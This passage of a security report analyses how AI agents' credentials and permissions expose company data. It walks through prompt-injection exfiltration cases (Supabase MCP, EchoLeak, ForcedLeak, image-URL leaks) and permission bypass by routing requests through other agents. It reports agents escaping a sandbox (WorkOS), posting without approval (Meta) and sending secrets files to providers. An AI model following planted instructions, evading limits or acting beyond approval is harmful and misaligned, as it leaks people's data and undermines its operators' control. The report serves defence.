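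Goel describes a modern counterpart, an assistant that helps developers across a company and runs on company-wide credentials. Suppose Tom, a developer, is not allowed to open the folder for an unreleased product. He asks the assistant how the product will work. The assistant searches the company's files and requests a design document with its own credential. The file server accepts the credential and returns the document, which the assistant summarises for Tom. Tom has now learned what is in a file he is not allowed to open, even though every component worked as designed.

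As in Hardy's story, the central failure is that the server approved the request based on the deputy's permissions, although the result went to someone who lacked them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) offers a test for this failure called data isolation, which requires that the permissions allow information to pass from its source to whoever receives it. Tom's summary fails that test even though the assistant had valid access to the document.

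In some respects Tom's case is harder to fix than Hardy's. Checking what users type would not help, because Tom, unlike Tymshare's user, named no file and may not even know that the folder exists. Tom's permissions also never reach the file server. The compiler had two authorities and mixed them up, whereas the assistant has only one to use, and it is too broad for Tom.

A developer could give the assistant both Tom's token and its own. But if the model chooses which to use, access depends partly on chance, and text in a document can influence the choice. The host software would have to choose instead.

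An agent can also get around its own permissions by going through another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent without permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. In some systems, the first agent can set up and launch a new agent to do the job. Restricting an agent's credentials therefore achieves little if that agent can pass requests to one with broader permissions.

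### When borrowing the user's permissions is safer

The obvious solution to Tom's case is for the assistant to use Tom's permissions. The file server would then deny the assistant access to exactly what it denies Tom. Goel recommends tokens that carry the user's authority without exceeding it. This approach is also practical, because the company has already decided what each employee may access. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes building on such existing policies as more realistic than recreating them for agents.

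Giving an agent the requester's permissions works well when one person asks, the answer goes only to that person, and her access is narrow. If a support clerk can open 1,200 tickets and 3,000 customer records, an agent with her permissions can reach 4,200 tickets and records, compared with 240,000 under the retailer's original tokens.

Borrowing a user's permissions is less safe when the user has broad access. The head of customer service can read and delete all 240,000 items, so an agent with her permissions can do more than one with the original read-only tokens. The GitHub token described earlier also gave an agent borrowed permissions. Companies often give people more access than they use, knowing that nobody will open 200,000 records by hand, but an agent could request them all in a few hours.

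Borrowed permissions also don't protect the user from outsiders. If a ticket contains a planted instruction, the agent may follow it with the employee's full authority, and the server's check will pass because the employee has access. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the ticket's author in the place of Tymshare's user. An agent with its own identity and narrow permissions would be safer here.

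If a finance director asks an agent a question in a group channel, everyone in the channel can read the answer, including people without the director's permissions. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that serve several people with different permissions. The safe rule would be to limit the agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. If the director can open 900 files and the newest member can open only 40 of them, the agent could use at most those 40, which could make it nearly useless to the director.

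Sometimes there is no suitable user whose permissions the agent can use. A customer who writes to the retailer has no account in the order database, and an agent that runs overnight may not be working for anyone in particular. The company then has to decide what permissions to give the agent itself.

A stronger design, proposed in *Overlaying Governance*, checks every action against both the agent's own permissions and the authority the user has delegated to it, and allows the action only if both permit it. Suppose the support agent's own permissions only let it read tickets and customer records. When it works for the clerk, it can read her 4,200 items but not her mailbox or payroll details. When it works for the head of customer service, it can read all 240,000 items but can't delete any.

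To apply this rule, the API needs to know both identities. A delegation token supplies them, while an impersonation token leaves out the agent. However, the "act" claim affects access only if the API's rules take it into account. Goel adds that such tokens require extra infrastructure and can complicate an agent's work when their scopes are narrow.

Even with both checks, the clerk's agent can reach 4,198 more items than the duplicate order requires. To block access to those items, the token would have to specify the ticket and the customer as well as the clerk and the agent.

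## Internal APIs and company data: interfaces built for trusted callers

Many internal APIs could not act on a token that precise. Developers usually built them for a few of the company's own programs or for employees on the company network, and these APIs may check only that the credential is valid or that the request comes from inside the network. Developers had little reason to add more checks while every caller was a program written by colleagues.

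*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) lists five assumptions in ordinary business APIs that fail when the caller is an agent. Three bear directly on exposure: that the caller already knows exactly which record it wants, that a screen will display the response, and that one request is enough for each user action. The other two concern borrowed permissions and uninformative error codes. Pan and Hou mainly want to make agents more reliable, and they are promoting a replacement design. But the same assumptions also help keep data private. For example, an API that returns too much does little harm if the calling program discards the excess.

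### The same order API, before and after

Suppose the retailer had its order API before it had an agent, and two programs call the API. One is a page for support clerks. A clerk types in an order number, the API returns the full record of 40 fields, and the page displays six of them. The 34 hidden fields include staff notes and a fraud score. The other program runs the warehouse and fetches the day's orders at midnight, so the API also has a function that returns a whole day's orders at once.

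The retailer then gives its support agent the same key. When a customer complains about a duplicate charge, the agent calls the function that previously only the warehouse program used, to check whether other customers had the same problem.

| | Clerk using the support page | Agent using the same API |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the request | The page's programmer, in advance | The model, during the task |
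| Typical request | One order, by number | All orders from one day |
| Fields visible | 6 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Values read | 60 orders × 6 = 360 in a working day | 2,000 orders × 40 = 80,000 in one call |
| Limit on volume | How fast the clerk can type | None, unless the API has one |

The API has not changed, but the page hid the fraud scores and the clerk's typing speed limited the number of requests. Neither restriction applies when the agent calls the API directly. A conscientious employee might have wanted to check the same thing, so the agent has done nothing strange.

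Agents that write their own database queries also explore the database before they answer. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases, and ran every task twice. The model averaged 12.67 queries per attempt, about seven of which checked what tables and columns existed and what they contained, often by fetching sample data. With hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38.

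These tasks were deliberately awkward and o3 is an old model by now, so the exact numbers won't apply to a retailer's support desk, but the reason for the exploration probably will. A programmer learns a database's layout once and writes it into the code, whereas an agent often has to discover it during the task. An account that could read only one customer's order would block most of that exploration, so developers have a practical reason to grant broad read access.

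### WorkOS: five days inside a sales tool

In October 2026, an outsider's AI agent extracted customer data from an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login and access-control software. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was running benchmark tests when the agent escaped its isolated environment and reached WorkOS unintentionally.

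Sales staff used the tool to look up customer accounts. It combined data from the company's customer relationship management (CRM), support and communication systems, so a caller who got into the tool could read from all of them. The agent first got into the tool's API on 25 October. It retrieved records in bulk on 30 October and had finished by the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems.

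The data included names, phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the company's first bulletin, reported no evidence that the agent had reached the production services its customers use. An independent forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only sales and support data, and matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher's own statement is the only evidence that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

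WorkOS identified four gaps in its own protections:

- The tool's API was reachable from the internet, although it should not have been.
- It accepted a predictable credential that developers had intended for use on their own machines.
- It had no rate limit, so the agent could send requests as fast as it liked.
- Monitoring did not detect the first access, and WorkOS discovered it five days later.

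Most of the company's internal tools had moved to a newer platform with stronger standard controls, but this one had not. WorkOS removed public access to it on 30 October. By the end of the next day, the company had also secured the tool's login, replaced the credentials for the connected services and restricted access to all its internal tools. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) adds that WorkOS now tests its internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the software the researcher had used.

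WorkOS had never granted this agent any access, but the incident still shows what an internal tool will return to a caller that passes the first check. The open network and the weak credential explain only how an outsider got in. Closing those two gaps would not restrict a company's own agent, which is already inside with a valid key. The missing rate limit and the slow detection would matter just as much if the retailer's support agent started downloading every customer record by mistake.

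### MCP servers in front of internal databases

An MCP server can open an old interface to callers its developers never anticipated. In the simplest design, the server has one key to an internal API or database and uses it for every tool call it passes on. The API can't distinguish these requests from those of any other trusted program. Pan and Hou point out that MCP leaves authorisation entirely to the tools behind it, so all five assumptions remain in place. If the retailer's order API returns 40 fields for any number of orders, an MCP server in front of it will do the same unless somebody adds a filter.

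Many MCP servers rely on fixed keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed a credential, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Companies' private servers may be more or less secure than these. Fixed keys also leak easily. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

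In 2025, a team at General Analysis demonstrated the risk of an overly powerful key, using the MCP server of Supabase, a database provider. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a company keeps its support tickets in the same database as a private table of access tokens for other services. The database has row-level security, rules that determine which rows each account may read or change.

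Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the permissions of the three parties that use this database. Customers can create only their own tickets and messages. Human support staff can read and answer tickets but cannot open sensitive tables. A developer's coding agent connects through the MCP server under an account called "service_role", which is exempt from row-level security and can run any query on any table.

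The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, files a ticket containing instructions to read the token table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent reads the planted text and may follow it, copying the tokens into the ticket.
4. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

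This is prompt injection, but the size of the leak depends on what the agent's account can access. The agent was doing a support worker's job with far broader permissions than a support worker has. A support worker fooled by the same message could not have complied, because their account can't open the token table.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase replied that no customer had reported a leak of this kind and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. It acknowledged that the server in the demonstration was running with higher privileges. Even if both points are true, row-level security does not restrict an account that is exempt from it. Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any instructions inside them. This reduced the risk without eliminating it, and the company advised against ever connecting agents directly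 to production data.

Supabase's documentation for the server now recommends using read-only mode and limiting access to one project, meaning one database and the services around it. A developer sets both options in the server's web address. The addresses that Supabase's dashboard generates include them, but the documentation's basic sample configuration does not. Without them, an agent can change data and reach every project in the organisation.

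Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, as Willison notes. The agent could still have read them, and an agent with an email tool could also send them out. The server's main query tool accepts raw SQL queries, so the agent can request any data that its account can read. The retailer could do better with a server whose only tool takes one order number and returns the six fields that the support page displays.

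### Secrets that leave without an attacker

Production passwords left one company during ordinary work, without anyone planting a message, as someone had to in the Supabase demonstration. The security company NordLayer found the case with its monitoring product. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code, from a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

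The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, named settings that programs read and that often include passwords. That exposed more credentials. The assistant then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing them.

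In the retailer's order lookup, the host software attaches the credential and the model never receives it. A coding assistant, however, can read files and run commands on the machine, and the output, like any tool result, goes to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. If the assistant needs one line of a file but reads all of it, the model also receives every password in the file. The host resends the conversation at each later step, so in a session with 30 more steps the provider would receive the same passwords 30 more times.

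The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a file of this kind, often named ".env", is a convenience for developers and not a security boundary. It adds that a written instruction not to read secrets expresses only a preference. Enforcing that instruction requires a rule outside the model that blocks the read.

Printed output can also expose credentials. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, the reusable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found credential leaks in 520 (3.1%). Among the leaks that came from vulnerable rather than malicious skills, 73.5% involved debugging output. A developer might print a token to check that it has loaded, for example. In an ordinary program, the token appears on the developer's screen, but agent software passes printed output to the model,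 so a user may be able to get the token by asking the agent for it.

Security teams can easily miss such leaks. Scanners typically search stored code for passwords, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's temporary output may never exist in a form these tools can scan.

When a developer using Anthropic's Claude Code approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found public copies of this file in 103,617 GitHub repositories. About 2% of those repositories exposed secrets, 2,539 in all, including the owner password of a medical-records database. Most belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also counted 63 affected organisations.

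Chen and colleagues define a credential leak as a credential reaching any recipient or channel that the software neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose. In NordLayer's case, reviewing code changes may have required the GitLab token but not the HR token or the production passwords, so sending those to the AI provider was a leak. That holds even though TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords, and even if the company's contract forbids the provider to keep or use what it receives.

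A good contract makes harm less likely, but the company can't inspect the provider's servers to confirm that the passwords are gone, so it has to replace them, much as it would after a theft. If the new passwords go into the same file, the next session may send those out too.

In NordLayer's second case, an employee used a separate API token to give an assistant access to internal documentation that the company's official MCP connection had appeared to block.

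### Does the Meta incident count?

In March 2026, sensitive company and user data at Meta became visible to employees who were not authorised to see it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer publicly on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, which exposed the data.

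The Verge puts the duration at almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. The statement about user data is compatible with the reports, since people can have access to data without misusing it, but it doesn't address the company data that the incident also exposed.

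This was exposure through agent access only if the agent's permissions opened the data. The agent gave advice, and the employee acted on it. The employee could have made the same mistake even if the agent had held no credentials for the affected systems. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

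An agent's reach should not include this kind of influence, because the employee could have tested the advice first. It does include a release pipeline that the agent can start, since the pipeline runs automatically once triggered. If reach covered everything that an agent's readers might do, any agent that could post on a company forum would have the combined permissions of the entire staff, and the concept would be useless for comparing agents.

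The incident is therefore mostly a case of bad advice. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reasonably lists it as an AI incident, but its AI-generated summary attributes the exposure to the agent and omits the employee who followed the agent's advice. A reader could easily mistake the incident for a failure of access control.

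Access also contributed, though less, because the agent could post on the forum without approval. If the agent had only been able to show the engineer a draft, the engineer might have spotted the error or might have posted the answer anyway.

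## SaaS platforms: hostile content and stolen connections

Internal APIs mostly serve callers inside the company, whereas anyone can put text into a SaaS platform by sending an email, opening a ticket or filling in a web form. Other companies also connect their software to these platforms through OAuth grants and keep the resulting tokens on their own servers. An attacker can therefore plant a message that steers a legitimate agent, or steal the agent's token and use it without the agent.

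No single defence stops both attacks. A model that ignored every planted instruction wouldn't stop a thief with a copied token, because the thief never contacts the model. Cancelling the token would stop the thief but not a planted message, which works through whatever connection the agent currently has.

### Outsiders' text beside private data

A ticketing platform shows support clerks a stranger's complaint alongside customers' addresses and order histories. A clerk knows which words came from the stranger, but when the retailer's agent handles the ticket, the host software joins its standing instructions, the complaint and the customer's records into one sequence of text for the model. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. Developers can't simply remove the tendency to follow instructions,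 because it is what makes the models useful.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both as text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that natural language is too flexible to check against a fixed format, the way a program can check a date. The security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, according to SC Media.

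In 1Password's 2026 survey, 47% of developers reported that an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a webpage, document, email or tool output, according to Help Net Security.

The 47% would include cases where an agent ran an outdated command from a project's own documentation or took an unintended action that did no harm, so it is not the share that attackers hit. 1Password's Jason Meller told Help Net Security that the agent often just follows a request that leads somewhere dangerous, without being tricked into disobeying anyone. In 1Password's own tests, models recognised phishing almost perfectly, but recognising it did not make an agent stop in the middle of a task.

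### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data out

The retailer's support agent has all three. It reads customer records, it reads tickets from strangers, and it can send email. Taking away any one of them would block the theft:

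| Condition removed | Change to the support agent | What a hostile ticket could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Its token opens only the ticket author's own orders | Data that the author already has |
| Untrusted content | It receives an order number and no free text | Nothing, because the planted text never reaches the model |
| Outward channel | It writes only plain-text notes that staff can read | Other customers' data may enter a note, but the attacker can't see it |

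Each change makes the agent less useful. An agent that never reads complaints can't answer most of them, and one that only writes notes leaves the replies to staff. The changes are also easy to get wrong. If the retailer removes the email tool but lets the agent reply to tickets, the attacker can read the stolen data in the reply. If it withholds the ticket text but the order record includes a delivery note the customer typed, outsiders' text still reaches the model.

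An agent with no email tool can still leak data by including an image in its answer. When a program loads the image, it sends the image's full web address to the server hosting it, and that address can include other information, such as a customer's name. Whoever runs the server can then read the name in its logs.

The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent that cannot send data out might still follow a planted instruction to issue a refund or delete a record. Kim and colleagues treat trust in outside input, sensitivity of data and freedom to act as separate design choices, each of which adds risk as developers allow more of it.

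### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email. It named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral describe the flow of data:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence.
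2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential details.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

The employee never has to open an attachment or click a link. She only has to use Copilot as usual.

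The attack got past each of Microsoft's defences along this route. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the email because it was worded like a request to a person. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common format. The program loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The planted instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

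Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't need to do anything. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. EchoLeak shows that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### ForcedLeak: a web form that Agentforce read

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies run agents on their customer records. The security company Noma found a leak in it that began with a form on a company's public website, where potential customers enter their details. Salesforce stores each submission as a "lead" for the sales staff.

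Salesforce Ben, a site that covers the company, describes how the leak worked. An attacker put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, the agent followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. It looked up sensitive information about other leads and sent it to the attacker's server through an image request.

Salesforce also restricted images to approved domains, but the registration for one of them had expired. According to Willison (2026), Noma's researchers registered that domain and showed that lead data arrived in their server's logs.

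Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had secured the expired domain and begun blocking agents from sending output to untrusted addresses by 8 September. Users were also advised to check existing leads for unusual submissions. A planted message can sit in the sales records for months and take effect only when somebody asks the agent about that lead.

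### Closing the way out

Salesforce closed the outward channel, which Willison describes as the usual repair. That repair leaves the agent as likely as before to follow planted text. The security company Reco later tested an Agentforce agent running on Anthropic's Fable 5 by planting a fake internal note in a lead record. The agent's instructions told it to treat such fields as passive data, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. An outsider gains nothing from that lookup unless the agent can also send the result out. Reco sells SaaS security and this is a single example, so the test shows that the failure still happens but not how often.

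Closing every channel is difficult because agents need some outside contact to be useful. Willison describes four more cases in which researchers turned a permitted action into a leak:

| Product | Permitted action | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Notion's agent, September 2025 | Search the web | The search query contained an address with client data in it |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Contact Anthropic's own servers | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
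| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Email the user's own inbox | Images in the email sent out download links for files when the user opened it |
| Claude chat, July 2026 | Open links on a page it had fetched | The agent spelled out personal details by following one link per letter |

In the last case, the researcher obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

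In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. Willison approves of the design because it doesn't depend on a model to recognise an attack. But he infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

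### How often injections succeed against 2026 models

The widest recent comparison comes from the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026. It uses a benchmark for indirect prompt injection from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

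| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic made the four most resistant models and published the comparison, although an outside firm designed the test. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

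Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The measured rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at the hardest ones add little. Attackers can also try more than 15 times. At 0.2% each, 1,000 hostile tickets sent to different retailers would produce about two successes. Real tickets may be cruder than the benchmark's attacks, or better adapted to a particular product.

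The attack success rate also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an attack tool that adapts to the model's responses succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. On the benchmark above, 0.5% of single attempts against the same model succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios.

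Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of their 720 attempts worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which of the agent's actions to allow. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

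Willison would like more independent confirmation. He describes a possible attack in which a project's instructions for running its tests include installing a malicious package. The agent would have good reason to install it, so it is hard to see how auto mode could detect the danger.

These results show progress, and an agent on one of the better models will ignore most planted instructions. But they are a weaker guide to how SaaS agents will behave, because the tests with the lowest attack success rates covered browsing and coding, not reading leads in a sales system. Reco's agent ran on Fable 5, one of the models that withstood all 720 attempts.

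### The life of an OAuth grant

A thief who steals an agent's connection doesn't need the model to make any mistake. Suppose that Dana, the retailer's support worker, connects an AI scheduling agent to her work mailbox. The grant then goes through several stages:

1. Dana logs in to the mail provider and approves the permissions that the agent requests.
2. The provider issues the agent's maker an access token and often a refresh token.
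3. The maker stores the tokens on its servers and renews its access as needed, so that the agent can work while Dana is offline.
4. The grant ends when someone revokes it or when the refresh token expires, if it ever does.

Dana's password is used only at the start, so if she resets it a month later, the maker's software may go on renewing its access. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, written by someone at the email security company Material, warns that OAuth tokens survive password resets. This isn't true everywhere, since a provider can choose to cancel grants when a password changes, but the procedure above doesn't require it to.

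Because an application's access is separate from the owner's password, a company that responds to a break-in by resetting passwords may leave the thief's access in place.

### Drift: tokens from a sales chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to their Salesforce records and other systems, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

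The theft began in Salesloft's GitHub account, where attackers downloaded code between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then reached Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's investigation of what the attackers did next. From 8 to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They ran queries to count and retrieve records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data platform.

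Google's investigators think the main purpose was to harvest such credentials. A support case may contain a password that a customer sent to get help, so an attacker who can read sales and support records can sometimes get into quite different systems.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. At first the theft seemed to affect only Salesforce connections, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the attackers may not have taken data from all of them.

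The Drift agent's only role in the theft was to hold the access tokens. The attackers used those tokens with their own programs, and the theft would have worked just as well with Drift's model switched off.

### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. One of its employees used a work account to sign up for an AI office suite from Context.ai, a small company. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the suite let AI agents act in users' other applications, and that the employee had granted "Allow All" permissions.

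In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment, shut the environment down and told one customer. In April, with information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which can remain valid after the server they were copied from is shut down.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" based on how customers had marked them, not on what they contained. It told customers to treat any keys and database passwords in the variables as exposed and to replace them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

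Neither company's account describes an AI agent doing anything in this attack. The intruder used a token that the suite held so that agents could use it. Context.ai points out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's own settings apparently allowed an employee to grant such broad access to a company account. That is a fair point, but Context.ai was holding the token when it was stolen.

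### Composio: a store of other companies' connections

Composio connects AI agents to other applications and stores the tokens for those connections, so developers don't have to build each one themselves. In May 2026, an attacker broke into Composio. Composio (2026) reports that the attacker tried many exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, before getting into an internal "agentic tool" that monitored infrastructure and reported faulty connectors.

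That tool gave access to the systems that repair connectors automatically. The attacker used them to register malicious tools and eventually ran their own code in the environment where Composio runs customers' tool calls. Composio's list of leaked connections includes 5,001 for GitHub and about 40 for other applications, some of them Composio's own test accounts. The attacker probably also had access to a store of 5,241 API keys.

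The attacker therefore got in partly through an agentic tool, unlike at Salesloft or Vercel. Composio doesn't say whether the attacker misled the tool's model or exploited an ordinary software flaw. The customers' agents played no part in the attack, though Composio stored their credentials.

In a Help Net Security article, Material says instead that the attack began with a stolen OAuth token. Composio reports that the attacker used some employees' Gmail tokens to obtain login links for secondary systems, but says the attacker first got in through the agentic tool. Composio's account is more reliable because the company had direct access to the evidence.

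The agent product Hyperagent uses Composio to connect to outside data sources. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent customers, some of whom may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent's own systems were not involved.

### Is this just an old integration problem?

Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, attributes the Vercel breach to the way an outside application stored tokens, not to any flaw in a language model or in MCP. The application kept broad, long-lived tokens for many users, and a single break-in exposed them. Companies have made that mistake for decades. Patch Day Alert's *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook* compares the breach to an April 2022 attack in which attackers stole tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI, two services for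 developers, and downloaded private code from dozens of organisations.

The objection is right about the mechanism, since even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the Drift theft or the Vercel breach. But agents probably change how many such tokens exist, how much each one permits and how long it lasts.

Composio said that 0.3% of its active connections leaked. NHIMG, a site about managing non-human identities, reports an estimate that if 0.3% is about 5,000 connections, the whole store held roughly 1.7 million live credentials. The estimate counts credentials rather than people, since one person can connect several applications.

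Agents also encourage broader permissions. The developer of a calendar program knows which requests it will send and can ask for access to the calendar alone, but a general-purpose agent's next task might involve email, a spreadsheet or a contract. Requesting access to everything at the start saves the user from approving each new kind of task, which is probably why an option like "Allow All" appeals to both developers and users.

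Some tasks, such as sorting email while the user is asleep, also require persistent access. In a 1Password survey reported by Help Net Security, 40% of developers said they give agents persistent access to systems and secrets, so the access remains after the task ends.

Agents probably make an old problem larger, but none of these figures has a pre-agent equivalent, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the growth is due to agents. Heroku and Travis CI also served many users, and Drift might have needed much the same access to Salesforce with a scripted chatbot. The Composio theft was narrower than it could have been, since nearly all of the leaked connections were for a single service.

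### Agents that come with the platform

A company can also acquire an agent without connecting one itself, when a SaaS provider builds it into a product the company already uses. ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle IT requests, had a serious flaw in its built-in agents and chat interface (CVE-2025-12420). The security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew only an employee's email address could pass as that employee, without a password or a second login step. The outsider could then direct a ready-made AI agent that acted with the employee's permissions. If the employee was an administrator, the agent could create a new administrator account for the attacker.

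Exploiting this ServiceNow flaw required neither a planted message nor a stolen token, because the chat interface relied on a secret that was the same for every customer and then accepted an email address as proof of identity. The agent made an ordinary login flaw worse because it could create records and accounts, whereas a simple chatbot might only have answered questions. In October 2025, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, but customers who host the software themselves had to install the update.

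Vendors and customers therefore share responsibility for an embedded agent. Only Microsoft could repair Copilot's link filter, and only Salesforce could remove the expired domain from its list. But Salesforce's customers had to search their own leads for planted text, and they decide which employees may use an agent and which records it can open.

The split is similar when a company builds its own agent on an outside service. O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, sets out how Composio divides the work after its breach:

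| Composio | The customer |
|---|---|
| Encrypts stored tokens and keeps them from the model | Chooses the tools that each session may use |
| Keeps each customer's connections separate | Filters sensitive data out of tool results |
| Blocks any call that the session's permissions exclude | Adds human approval before irreversible actions |
| Stops calls through a deleted connection | Makes sure that the connected application cancels the token too |

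When a customer deletes a connection in Composio, Composio does not ask the connected application to cancel the token unless the customer selects that option. Composio also keeps the full contents of requests and responses for up to a year by default, so a retailer that never changes the setting has a second copy of its customers' records on Composio's servers.

Sometimes individual employees have to do the customer's share of the work. Notion lets its users decide whether to connect services such as GitHub, Gmail and Jira to its agent. Any of these might add a new way for data to leak, and Willison thinks those users are unlikely to understand the threat.

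## Cloud infrastructure: agents that can change or delete live resources

An agent on a SaaS platform can usually change only records and settings, but in cloud infrastructure, an agent with the right credential can delete an entire database.

### Control-plane calls and data calls

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes the control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources, from the data plane, which does the resources' ordinary work, such as reading or writing items in a database table.

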